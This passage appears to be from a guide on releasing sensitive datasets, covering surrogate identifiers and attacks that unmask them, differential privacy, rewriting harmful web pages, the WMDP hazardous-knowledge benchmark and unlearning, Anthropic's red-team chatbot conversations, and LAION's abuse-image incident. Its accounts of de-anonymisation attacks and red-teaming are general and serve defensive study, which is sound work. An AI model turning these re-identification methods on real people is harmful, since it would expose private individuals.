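1. The agency treats the answers of everyone it did not survey as missing data.
2. It fits a statistical model to the real answers and uses the model to fill in the missing ones. It repeats this several times, with some randomness, to get several versions of the whole population.
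3. It draws a sample from each version and publishes those samples.

Someone who wants the average income of nurses calculates it in every sample. If the results vary widely, they know the estimate is unreliable. The published answers are invented but keep the patterns the model captured, and any pattern the agency left out is lost. In the same year Roderick Little, another statistician, suggested replacing only the sensitive values and leaving the rest of each record unchanged.

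Both ideas suit a table of incomes, because its users want averages rather than individual incomes. Owners of labelled text have tried substitutes for personal details, harmful writing and dangerous knowledge, with very different results.

### Hiding in plain sight

A surrogate is a realistic false value put in place of a real one. Suppose a detector finds every identifier in the invented letter about Maren Osk except the name of her town. If the owner replaces the detected identifiers with placeholders, the letter reads "NAME, born in YEAR, is a nurse in Tarnwick", and any reader can see that Tarnwick is real. With surrogates, it might read "Ines Holm, born in 1983, is a nurse in Tarnwick", and the reader can't tell which details are real.

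Carrell, Malin and colleagues proposed this for medical notes in *Hiding in plain sight* (2013). Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 identifiers and the detector has 95% recall. The owner replaces 950 of them with surrogates, and 50 real ones remain, so someone who picks an identifier blindly has a 5% chance of picking a real one. At 99% recall, only ten real identifiers remain and a blind guess is right 1% of the time.

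Readers may be able to tell some surrogates from real identifiers, because a surrogate can clash with the rest of the text. In a pilot study, two trained medical chart reviewers and a health data specialist read 81 notes. The results suggested that surrogates could hide about 90% of the missed identifiers, at least in notes with an average or high density of personal details. At that rate, 45 of the 50 missed identifiers in the example would go unnoticed, so the owner would have protected 99.5% of all identifiers.

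A later experiment with 800 real clinic notes was less encouraging. The attacker trained a detector on the released notes to imitate the original one, then suspected that any identifiers the new detector missed were real, since similar detectors tend to miss similar things. The attacker correctly suspected 211 (68%) of the 310 real identifiers left in the notes, and wrongly suspected 191 surrogates. With the same success rates, an attacker in the example above would suspect about 65 identifiers, of which 34 would be real. Slightly more than half of the suspects would therefore be real, compared with one in twenty of all the identifiers. But the attacker still missed about a third of the real identifiers, and could not tell which of the suspects were real.

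Publishing personal-data labels with the surrogate text would do far more damage than this attack. Every labelled identifier would be fake, so any unlabelled ones would be real identifiers that the detector had missed. If the owner publishes the detector, an attacker also doesn't need to imitate it. Publishing an older version of the text with placeholders is just as revealing, because anyone can compare the two versions and see which identifiers the owner replaced.

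The choice of surrogates also affects how easily a reader can spot a name the software missed. Suppose Osk's name appears ten times in a longer letter and the software always replaces it with "Holm". If it misses one mention, "Osk" appears once among nine Holms and looks out of place. Using a new false name for every mention would hide the mistake but make the letter hard to follow. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) tests a compromise in which each surrogate depends partly on chance and partly on the one before it. This consistently outperformed the usual method of repeating one false name.

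Stanford Medicine uses surrogates in its working research database. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (2023), its software took account of gender but not ethnicity when choosing false names. A reader might therefore conclude that a name is false because it fits badly with a patient's language or background, which makes the names that fit well more likely to be real.

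### Leaks from generated text

Even perfect surrogates leave Osk's diagnosis and immigration status in the letter. An owner could instead train a model on all the charity's letters and publish new letters the model writes. This is closer to Rubin's proposal, but the new letters may still reveal something about the old ones.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested both text with identifiers removed and synthetic text. They argue that most earlier tests only looked for leftover identifiers such as names. Their simulated attacker already knows a few harmless facts about a person and uses them to find the matching record. In tests on medical records and chatbot conversations, even minor clues, such as a mention of someone's speech patterns, helped reveal their age or history of substance use. A commercial tool for removing personal data failed to protect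 74% of the information in one medical dataset.

Other researchers object that such attacks can look stronger than they are, because a language model that saw the original text in training may be repeating what it memorised instead of working anything out from the clues. Outsiders can't rule this out when the developer keeps the training data secret. These researchers therefore used Czech court announcements and personal travel videos, which were very unlikely to be in any model's training data. The objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general finding. The AI agent described earlier, which appeared to identify some of Anthropic's interviewees, could search the web and did not have to rely on memory.

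Generated text can also reveal whose records the owner used. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker with only the synthetic text can guess better than chance whether a particular record was in the generator's training data. Very strange records left few traces because the generator rarely produced anything like them, but records that began in an ordinary way and ended with something rare left more. A typical letter to an advice charity with one unusual detail could well fit that description.

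### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set S of possible results:

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S)

In words, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. Suppose someone suspects that Osk's letter was in the dataset. Whatever the owner publishes, the odds that the suspicion is right can grow by at most that factor:

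| ε | Most the odds can grow | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

To generate private text, developers train a model with differential privacy, limiting how much any one record can change the model and adding random noise to each update. The resulting privacy guarantee also covers everything the model writes afterwards, however much anyone studies it. At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out very little, although real attacks usually reveal much less than it allows.

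This protection reduces accuracy. Xin and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the leaks but made the text much less useful. Differential privacy also protects only the data used in the private training run. If the generator had already been trained on public web pages about Osk, it could still produce text about her.

The owner also has to decide what counts as one person's records. If the guarantee covers one document at a time and a person appears in k documents, the limit for that person is e^(kε), which grows exponentially with k. A guarantee for single pages would give almost no protection to something repeated as often as the Common Crawl key described earlier.

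### Rewriting harmful web pages

Rewriting a page is an option when the harm lies in how it treats its subject. Maini and colleagues wanted their model to learn about subjects such as the Holocaust without absorbing hateful writing about them. They had a commercial model score a sample of public web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They then scored a larger number of pages with two classifiers, a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same written instructions as the commercial model and a much smaller text classifier.

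The team kept the higher of each page's two scores so that fewer harmful pages would be missed. This also kept the false positives from both classifiers, and small models can produce odd ones. One small model the team tried gave a page of Christmas worksheets a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

The treatment of each page depended on its score:

| Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | Kept as it was |
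| 1 to 3 | Rewritten, for example as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child |
| 4 or 5 | Turned into a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why |

The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens. A model also turned the refusal dialogues into short moral lessons in the style of an educational website. Models trained with these additions resisted attacks better than a model trained only on the safest pages.

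The rewriting instructions required the model to keep every idea, explain why sensitive ideas were sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. Simpler instructions had produced bland summaries that left out important details. Rewrites produced with the final instructions can also lose facts. In one of the paper's examples, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child who asks about an old picture. The parent begins by explaining racism and lynching, but the opening exchange doesn't mention the town or the year.

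The researchers checked what harmful detail survived rewriting by counting phrases linked to 14 categories of harm. Rewriting greatly reduced the number of these phrases but did not remove them all. The researchers consider this right, because a text that explains a sensitive subject has to mention it. But counting phrases is a poor test for dangerous detail, because a harmless history lesson about a massacre contains alarming phrases, while a politely rewritten set of instructions might contain none and still work. It would be better to have experts check a sample of the rewritten pages for usable instructions.

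A rewrite that keeps every idea and explains it clearly to schoolchildren would be close to the worst possible treatment of dangerous technical material. The team reduced this risk by turning the worst pages into refusals, but a dangerous page that both classifiers underrated would still go to the rewriter. The refusals can also reproduce harmful details, because the instructions ask for an invented request containing "problematic elements from the original text". If a page had scored 5 for publishing someone's home address, the request might repeat the address.

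### How the release affects relabelling

Maini and colleagues released the rewritten pages, the refusal dialogues and the moral lessons, along with the full scoring instructions and a classifier slightly larger than the small one they had used. The original pages are public, so anyone can relabel them with this classifier and get similar scores without designing a scale or paying for labelled examples.

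The rewritten pages are also weak pointers to the originals, because any names and facts that survive could lead a reader back to them through an ordinary search. Deleting the score column would not prevent this. Every rewritten page came from one that scored between 1 and 3, so being in the set already shows roughly what the original scored.

The harm from this release is probably small. The later audit with a stronger model showed that the classifier's top scores are very inaccurate, and most of what it finds is ordinary toxicity that people can find elsewhere. The release also gave other developers a large training set and a filter they could inspect and improve. It would be much harder to defend if the classifier could reliably identify working instructions for weapons.

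### Proxy questions in WMDP

A good exam on making weapons would also teach people about making weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by testing neighbouring knowledge. Its questions cover research that comes before a dangerous step, less sensitive parts of the same subject, or single components of an attack. The answers help researchers judge whether the test-taker is likely to have the dangerous knowledge too.

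The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts review every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and took legal advice on US export controls.

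This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. The model Zephyr-7B had similar accuracy on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the more dangerous ones. But this result comes from one small model, and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

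The unlearning results also show a drawback of using proxies. The team's method scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful papers, while keeping that activity the same on encyclopedia text. Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its score on a broad general knowledge test fell by only one point. But its score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. Removing the neighbouring knowledge also removed knowledge that students and doctors need.

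### What WMDP released and kept back

The questions are public, but the biology papers used for unlearning were released only through a request form. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that provides the form, asks applicants for their affiliations and collaborators and requires them to agree not to share the papers without permission. It tells them to email if the papers haven't arrived within 24 hours, so the checks can't have been very long.

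Li and colleagues published the search terms they used to collect cybersecurity text but withheld their biology keywords. Withholding the keywords probably protects little, since anyone can take technical terms from the more than a thousand public biology questions. Withholding the private questions is more useful because they contain experts' unpublished judgements. The team acknowledges that even the public benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use".

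The benchmark also changed after its release. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave a total of 4,157 questions. In April 2024 the center removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. Comparing versions of a dataset normally exposes its most dangerous items, but comparing these two mostly reveals low-risk questions because the team had removed the most hazardous ones before release.

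Researchers still use WMDP widely. In mid-2026, CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face showed about 25,700 recent downloads of the questions and 565 of the biology papers. Many were probably repeat downloads by the same people or by automatic tests, but 565 is still a lot of copies to track. O'Brien and colleagues used even this safer proxy as training data for an attack when they tested their biology filter.

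Li and colleagues note that many of the benchmark's biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably been trained on, so a correct answer may reflect memory more than understanding. They add that a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model could help someone through a long project. The team expects a model with a low score to lack dangerous knowledge, but does not treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous. GPT-4 already scored 82% on the biology questions in 2024, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

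### Why dangerous instructions have no safe copy

Whether a substitute works depends on what its users need to stay true:

| Use | What has to stay true | What can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training software to find names | What names look like and where they appear | Whose names they are |
| Studying how doctors describe a disease | The medical details | Names and addresses |
| Training a toxicity filter | How people write abuse | Who wrote it and about whom |
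| Checking whether a model knows a dangerous method | The method | Nothing important |

The harm to Osk comes from the link between the letter and a real person. Most users don't need that link, so surrogates can break it and leave the rest of the letter useful. Dangerous instructions are harmful because they work, and a faithful copy works too, whoever or whatever wrote it, even with different names or a different style. An invented insult falls between the two. It doesn't target the original victim, but someone could use a million such insults to train an abusive model.

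Differential privacy doesn't solve this either, because it hides only what is particular to one record. If a thousand documents describe the same dangerous method, a generator can learn the method from them and repeat it without breaking the privacy guarantee. If only one document describes it, strong differential privacy would probably hide the method, but then the synthetic text would be useless for studying it.

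Synthetic versions of harmful text could be more dangerous than the originals. A capable model can clarify a confusing source, fill in missing steps and write as many versions as a training run needs. The varied rewrites that helped O'Brien and colleagues train their filter could also help someone teach the material to a model.

A dataset owner could replace the critical details in harmful instructions with false ones. A filter trained on the altered text might work nearly as well as one trained on the original, since it probably relies more on vocabulary and style than on whether each step is correct. But whoever alters the text has to know which details are critical, and if they miss one, an expert may be able to use it to correct the rest. Researchers also can't use the altered text to test whether a model can produce the real method.

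WMDP's proxy questions avoid the problem because they only approximate the dangerous knowledge. The closer a question is to that knowledge, the better it measures it and the more it reveals. Proxies therefore work well for comparing models or testing unlearning methods. They can't show an auditor which harmless documents a filter wrongly removed, because that requires the documents themselves.

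## Choosing a release and managing it afterwards

An owner rarely has to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, because the items, labels, classifier and code can go to different people on different terms. The estimates from earlier sections fit into a decision with seven steps:

1. **Name the users and the least each one needs.** Someone training a model may need only cleaned text, and an auditor may need only error rates.
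2. **Estimate enrichment and relabelling cost.** Compare the labels with the best method people already have, not with random picking.
3. **Rate the severity and ask who bears it.** People who agreed to take part in a study are in a different position from people whose pages a crawler collected.
4. **Ask whether anyone can undo the release.** An owner can always publish more later but can't take copies back, so it makes sense to start small when the estimates are shaky.
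5. **Choose the least restrictive option that is sufficient.** A gated release is sufficient only if the owner could accept a public leak.
6. **Test it.** Ask a colleague to try to rebuild whatever the release leaves out.
7. **Record the reasons,** including each estimate, who made it and when to check it again.

Severity comes third because almost any label could help somebody do harm, so an owner who starts with the worst case will usually withhold everything. Asking first what people need often shows that nobody needs the riskiest part.

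### The 2005 guidelines for sensitive maps

US agencies have had a similar procedure for maps since 2005. It comes from *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data*, published by the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates federal mapping data. The procedure has 14 steps and is based partly on the RAND study described earlier. An agency starts with RAND's tests of usefulness, uniqueness and public benefit, and safeguards are justified only if all three favour them. If they do, the agency first tries to change the data, then applies the same tests to the changed version. It restricts access only if changing the data would not work or it lacks the authority to change them.

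Parts of the committee's guidance improve on the seven steps above. The committee tells agencies to start their records before they judge the risk, which makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards. It also has them check that they have the authority to change or restrict the data. A dataset owner should do the same, because a licence or contract may rule out an option. The committee warns that security advisers tend to overestimate risks and may not know what other sources exist, while the benefits are spread among outside users whom the agency may never hear from.

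The uniqueness test works less well for labels, because each document may be public elsewhere even when the flagged set is not. The committee recognises that data made by combining sources "present special challenges", but mainly advises agencies to apply the same steps to the combined data and consult the original sources. It also includes no step for checking whether a release can be undone, and largely leaves open how to enforce restrictions on people who get the data second-hand.

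The committee warns that blurring part of an aerial photograph may draw attention to the building underneath, much as a placeholder draws attention to a missing name. It forbids disinformation but lets agencies shift map points at random if they document the change. By that standard, a dataset's owner may include surrogates and decoys as long as the owner tells users about them.

### Three invented cases

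The three datasets below have invented numbers and lead to different decisions.

| Dataset | Harmful items | Flagged items | Precision | Enrichment factor | Relabelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion web pages (health labels) | 500,000 | 600,000 | 75% | 1,500 | $2,000 |
| 1 million chat logs (abuse labels) | 80,000 | 90,000 | 80% | 10 | $50 |
| 5 million scientific papers (danger labels) | 40,000 | 25,000 | 80% | 100 | $1 million |

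The labels on the web pages mark email addresses and passages about the health of identifiable people. Simple patterns find email addresses almost as well as the labels do, so the owner can replace the addresses with placeholders and say so. Someone could reproduce most of the health labels for $2,000 by running a keyword search and paying to run a model on the 20 million results. But people training models have no use for a list of patients, and the patients never agreed to be listed.

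The owner therefore removes the 600,000 flagged pages (0.06% of the corpus) before the first release, deletes the health labels and publishes only a total. If the owner had already rejected 2 billion other pages from the same public crawl as spam or poor text, someone who compared the corpus with the crawl would find the 450,000 correctly flagged pages scattered among those rejects, at about one in 4,400. But if the owner published the exact quality filter, anyone could rerun it and see which good pages were missing. The colleague who tests the release should try this.

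This decision depends on the precision estimate. If only 5% of the flagged pages described an identifiable person, the owner would be discarding 570,000 harmless pages, many of them probably medical advice. The labels would be little better than the keyword search, which has a precision of 2%. In that case, the owner should keep the pages in the corpus and improve the labels before removing anything.

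The chat logs come from 100,000 adults on a gaming service who agreed to let researchers publish them, and the dataset's owner has replaced their names with made-up ones. People building abuse filters need both the text and the labels. Anyone with the text could relabel it for $50, so withholding the labels would achieve almost nothing. The owner publishes both behind a content warning, but removes the account numbers that link one person's chats together.

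The choice of release for these logs depends on how many speakers a stranger could identify. The owner knows who the speakers are, so can have an AI agent try to name 500 of them, at $1 to $4 each, and check the results. If the agent gets ten right, about 2,000 people in the whole dataset could be exposed as abusers or as targets of abuse. In that case, the owner should offer the logs only as a vetted download.

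Experts spent 10,000 hours picking out 25,000 papers that they considered dangerous. A model could read all 5 million abstracts for about $1,500, but only 10% of the papers it flagged would be dangerous. The experts' list would save an adversary a great deal of work, the possible harm is severe and would fall on the public, and nobody could recall a leaked copy. The owner therefore withholds the list even from vetted applicants. Auditors can send code to a secure environment designed around the Five Safes, but they get back only counts.

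Developers who want to filter their training data can use a cruder public list of 500,000 papers from the relevant fields, including all 25,000. At most 8% of those papers can be dangerous, so it is a worse guide to them than the cheap model's list. Filtering with it removes a tenth of the literature from the training data. Before releasing it, the owner must check that combining the two lists doesn't reveal much more than either does alone.

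The cheap model's accuracy is the most important estimate to recheck, and the owner should test it again about every six months because models improve quickly. If its precision rose to 70% and it found about as many dangerous papers as the experts had, the experts' list would add little, and the owner could share the list with vetted developers.

### Anthropic's red-team conversations

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's chatbots say harmful things. The company published all 38,961 conversations but not the classifier that scored them for harmlessness. The paper gives no reason for withholding the classifier.

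The team did explain why it released the conversations:

| Reason | Does it hold now? |
|---|---|
| For: few others could afford to collect them | Less, because models can now write attacks cheaply |
| For: they help people build filters and study attacks | Yes, although the chatbots are long out of date |
| For: an earlier, smaller release had proved useful | Yes, and more datasets like it are now public |
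| Against: someone could train a harmful model on them | Yes, but there are now many other ways to get one |
| Against: they might expose weaknesses in systems in use | Hardly for these chatbots, but fully for new ones |
| Against: they might contain personal details | Yes, and identifying people has become easier |
| Against: they could upset readers | Yes |
| Against: people could quote the worst parts in the press | Yes, but this mainly harms the company |

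The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. That expense made the release valuable to researchers, but also to anyone who wanted to train a harmful model. Attacks that models can generate cheaply weaken both the case for release and the case against it. Human attacks may still be worth collecting if, as Zaghouani and colleagues argue, models are bad at inventing realistic disguises for harmful requests.

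The privacy risk has probably grown the most. Each record has a number identifying the worker who wrote it, and about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so these numbers link an average of more than 600 conversations for each of them. Ganguli and colleagues stated that nobody could identify individuals from the data, but that claim is less convincing now that AI agents can name forum users from their comments. These workers would be harder to identify than forum users, since they were often playing a part and were told not to give personal details. The worker numbers are also useful for research, because the team used them to adjust for some workers being better attackers than others. An owner making the same release today could share the worker numbers only with vetted researchers.

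Withholding the classifier probably protected little even in 2022. Every published conversation included the classifier's lowest score for the chatbot's replies, so anyone could sort the conversations by score or train a similar classifier on the scores. The team listed building such classifiers among the dataset's intended uses. Withholding it protects even less now that Maini and colleagues have published their own safety classifier.

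Releasing the conversations still looks like the right decision. Ganguli and colleagues were less comfortable with how they had made it. They had consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who mostly favoured release, but the team felt it had decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions.

### What an owner can publish without the items

An owner who withholds a flagged set can still publish a good deal about it. The Data Safety Report Card proposed by Maini and colleagues charts how safety scores are distributed in a sample of the data. It also shows, for each part of the training mix, how often phrases linked to each of 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens.

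The card makes datasets easy to compare, and anyone with the corpus can repeat the phrase counts. But the self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", so a page telling people where to get help counts as harmful content.

Error rates are more informative. Maini and colleagues report that their public classifier caught 89% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, had rated unsafe to any degree, but only 66% of the more serious ones. Both figures are calculated as if GPT-4o-mini's labels were correct, but a stronger model later overturned most of the project's highest scores. An owner should therefore say whose labels the error rates are measured against, and report the rates separately for each language, dialect and type of source.

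In a sampled audit, an outsider reads a random selection of items and checks the labels. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 unflagged pages and finds nothing harmful. Dividing 3 by the sample size, a standard rule of thumb, gives 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged page in 1,000 is harmful. In a corpus of a billion pages, almost a million harmful pages could still be unflagged.

The owner could also cheat by correcting the labels that the auditor is about to check. To rule this out, the owner can add a long secret string to the complete label file and publish a single hash of the result before the audit. The auditor then chooses the sample using numbers that nobody could have predicted, such as the results of a later lottery draw, and checks that the file still matches the hash. Outsiders can't use this hash to test which documents are on the list, as they could if the owner published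 a separate hash for each document.

Everyone else still has to trust the auditor. They can't check how the filter treated a particular page, and a small sample will probably miss rare kinds of harm. Someone whose blog has disappeared from a corpus also can't tell from an error rate whether the filter removed it by mistake. A lookup service could let verified site owners find out without exposing the rest of the list.

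### Copies, versions and removal requests

A dataset can stay in use long after its owner loses interest. NudeNet, for example, was available for years before anyone reported the abuse images in it. Before release, the owner should decide who will look after the dataset and for how long. Anthropic disclosed that it "hosts, but does not maintain" its red-team conversations, but it set out no process for correcting or removing a conversation beyond contacting the company.

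Version numbers let researchers say which data they used and let the owner warn people about a particular release. However, Thiel told Hendrix that many datasets are kept in systems that record every edit, so deleting a few thousand abuse links would create a public list of those links. Owners can reduce this risk by logging only the number of removals and a broad reason, and by no longer offering old versions for open download.

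Owners also need an address for reports and someone to read them. In August 2022 a user told Hugging Face about an entry in LAION-5B whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. According to 404 Media, one of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but they had removed the entry anyway. Seven months is far too long to leave such a report unanswered. The contact page should also tell people to send suspected abuse material to a child-protection hotline, not to the dataset's owner.

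Removal requests are easier to check if the requester and the dataset's owner count the same thing. Human Rights Watch (2024) said it had found images of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset, 720 in all. LAION recorded 399 links from the organisation. Both figures may be right, since one photograph can show several children, but the totals don't show whether LAION dealt with every child's case. The owner could give each request a reference number and privately confirm which links it removed.

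When something goes wrong with a released dataset, the owner has to reach people who already have copies. A request form gives the owner a list of addresses, even if it stops few dishonest applicants. LAION now asks for an affiliation before people can download its cleaned index. In 2023 it posted a notice on its website urging everyone with the old index to delete it or remove suspect links. A public notice can also lead people to look for the problem, so the owner should ask known holders to replace the affected version before publishing details.

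### LAION's complaint about the Stanford audit

LAION complained in August 2024 that it had learned of Thiel's findings from Bloomberg, one day before the Stanford Internet Observatory published them. It said the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months, and that good security practice is to tell the affected organisation first so that it can act. The day before publication, LAION told the Associated Press that it was taking its datasets down, according to Fortune (2023).

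The researchers' side has to be reconstructed from what they said at the time. Thiel told Hendrix that the work began in about September 2023, after an outside party reported suspicious entries but could not get anyone to act. None of those entries matched known abuse images, but further searching found matches. The Stanford Internet Observatory said its researchers had reported the image links and that the images were being removed. In the interview, given eight months before LAION's complaint, Thiel did not explain why Stanford gave no earlier warning.

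LAION has a good point about timing. It took its datasets down within about a day of hearing the news, so a private warning after the first confirmed matches could have stopped new downloads weeks earlier. The slow response to an earlier report is a reason to give a warning with a short deadline rather than no warning.

The researchers were right, though, to report the links to organisations that could get the images removed, because removing an image breaks its link in every copy of the index, including copies that remained after the index was taken down. Warning a dataset's owner early also carries a risk, because an owner in a hurry might delete only the known links and so reveal them. Whoever gives the warning should therefore advise the owner to take the whole dataset offline first.

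Cleaning a dataset properly takes much longer than taking it down. Thiel sent LAION the first details in February 2024 and a list of 3,114 image fingerprints in April. Child-protection organisations supplied millions more, and LAION released the new index at the end of August, more than eight months after the takedown.

Dataset owners can make the reporting of problems less haphazard by publishing a contact address and promising to reply within, say, two working days. A researcher who finds a serious problem could then describe it without sending the items, give the owner a week to take the dataset down, and publish the finding sooner if nobody answers.
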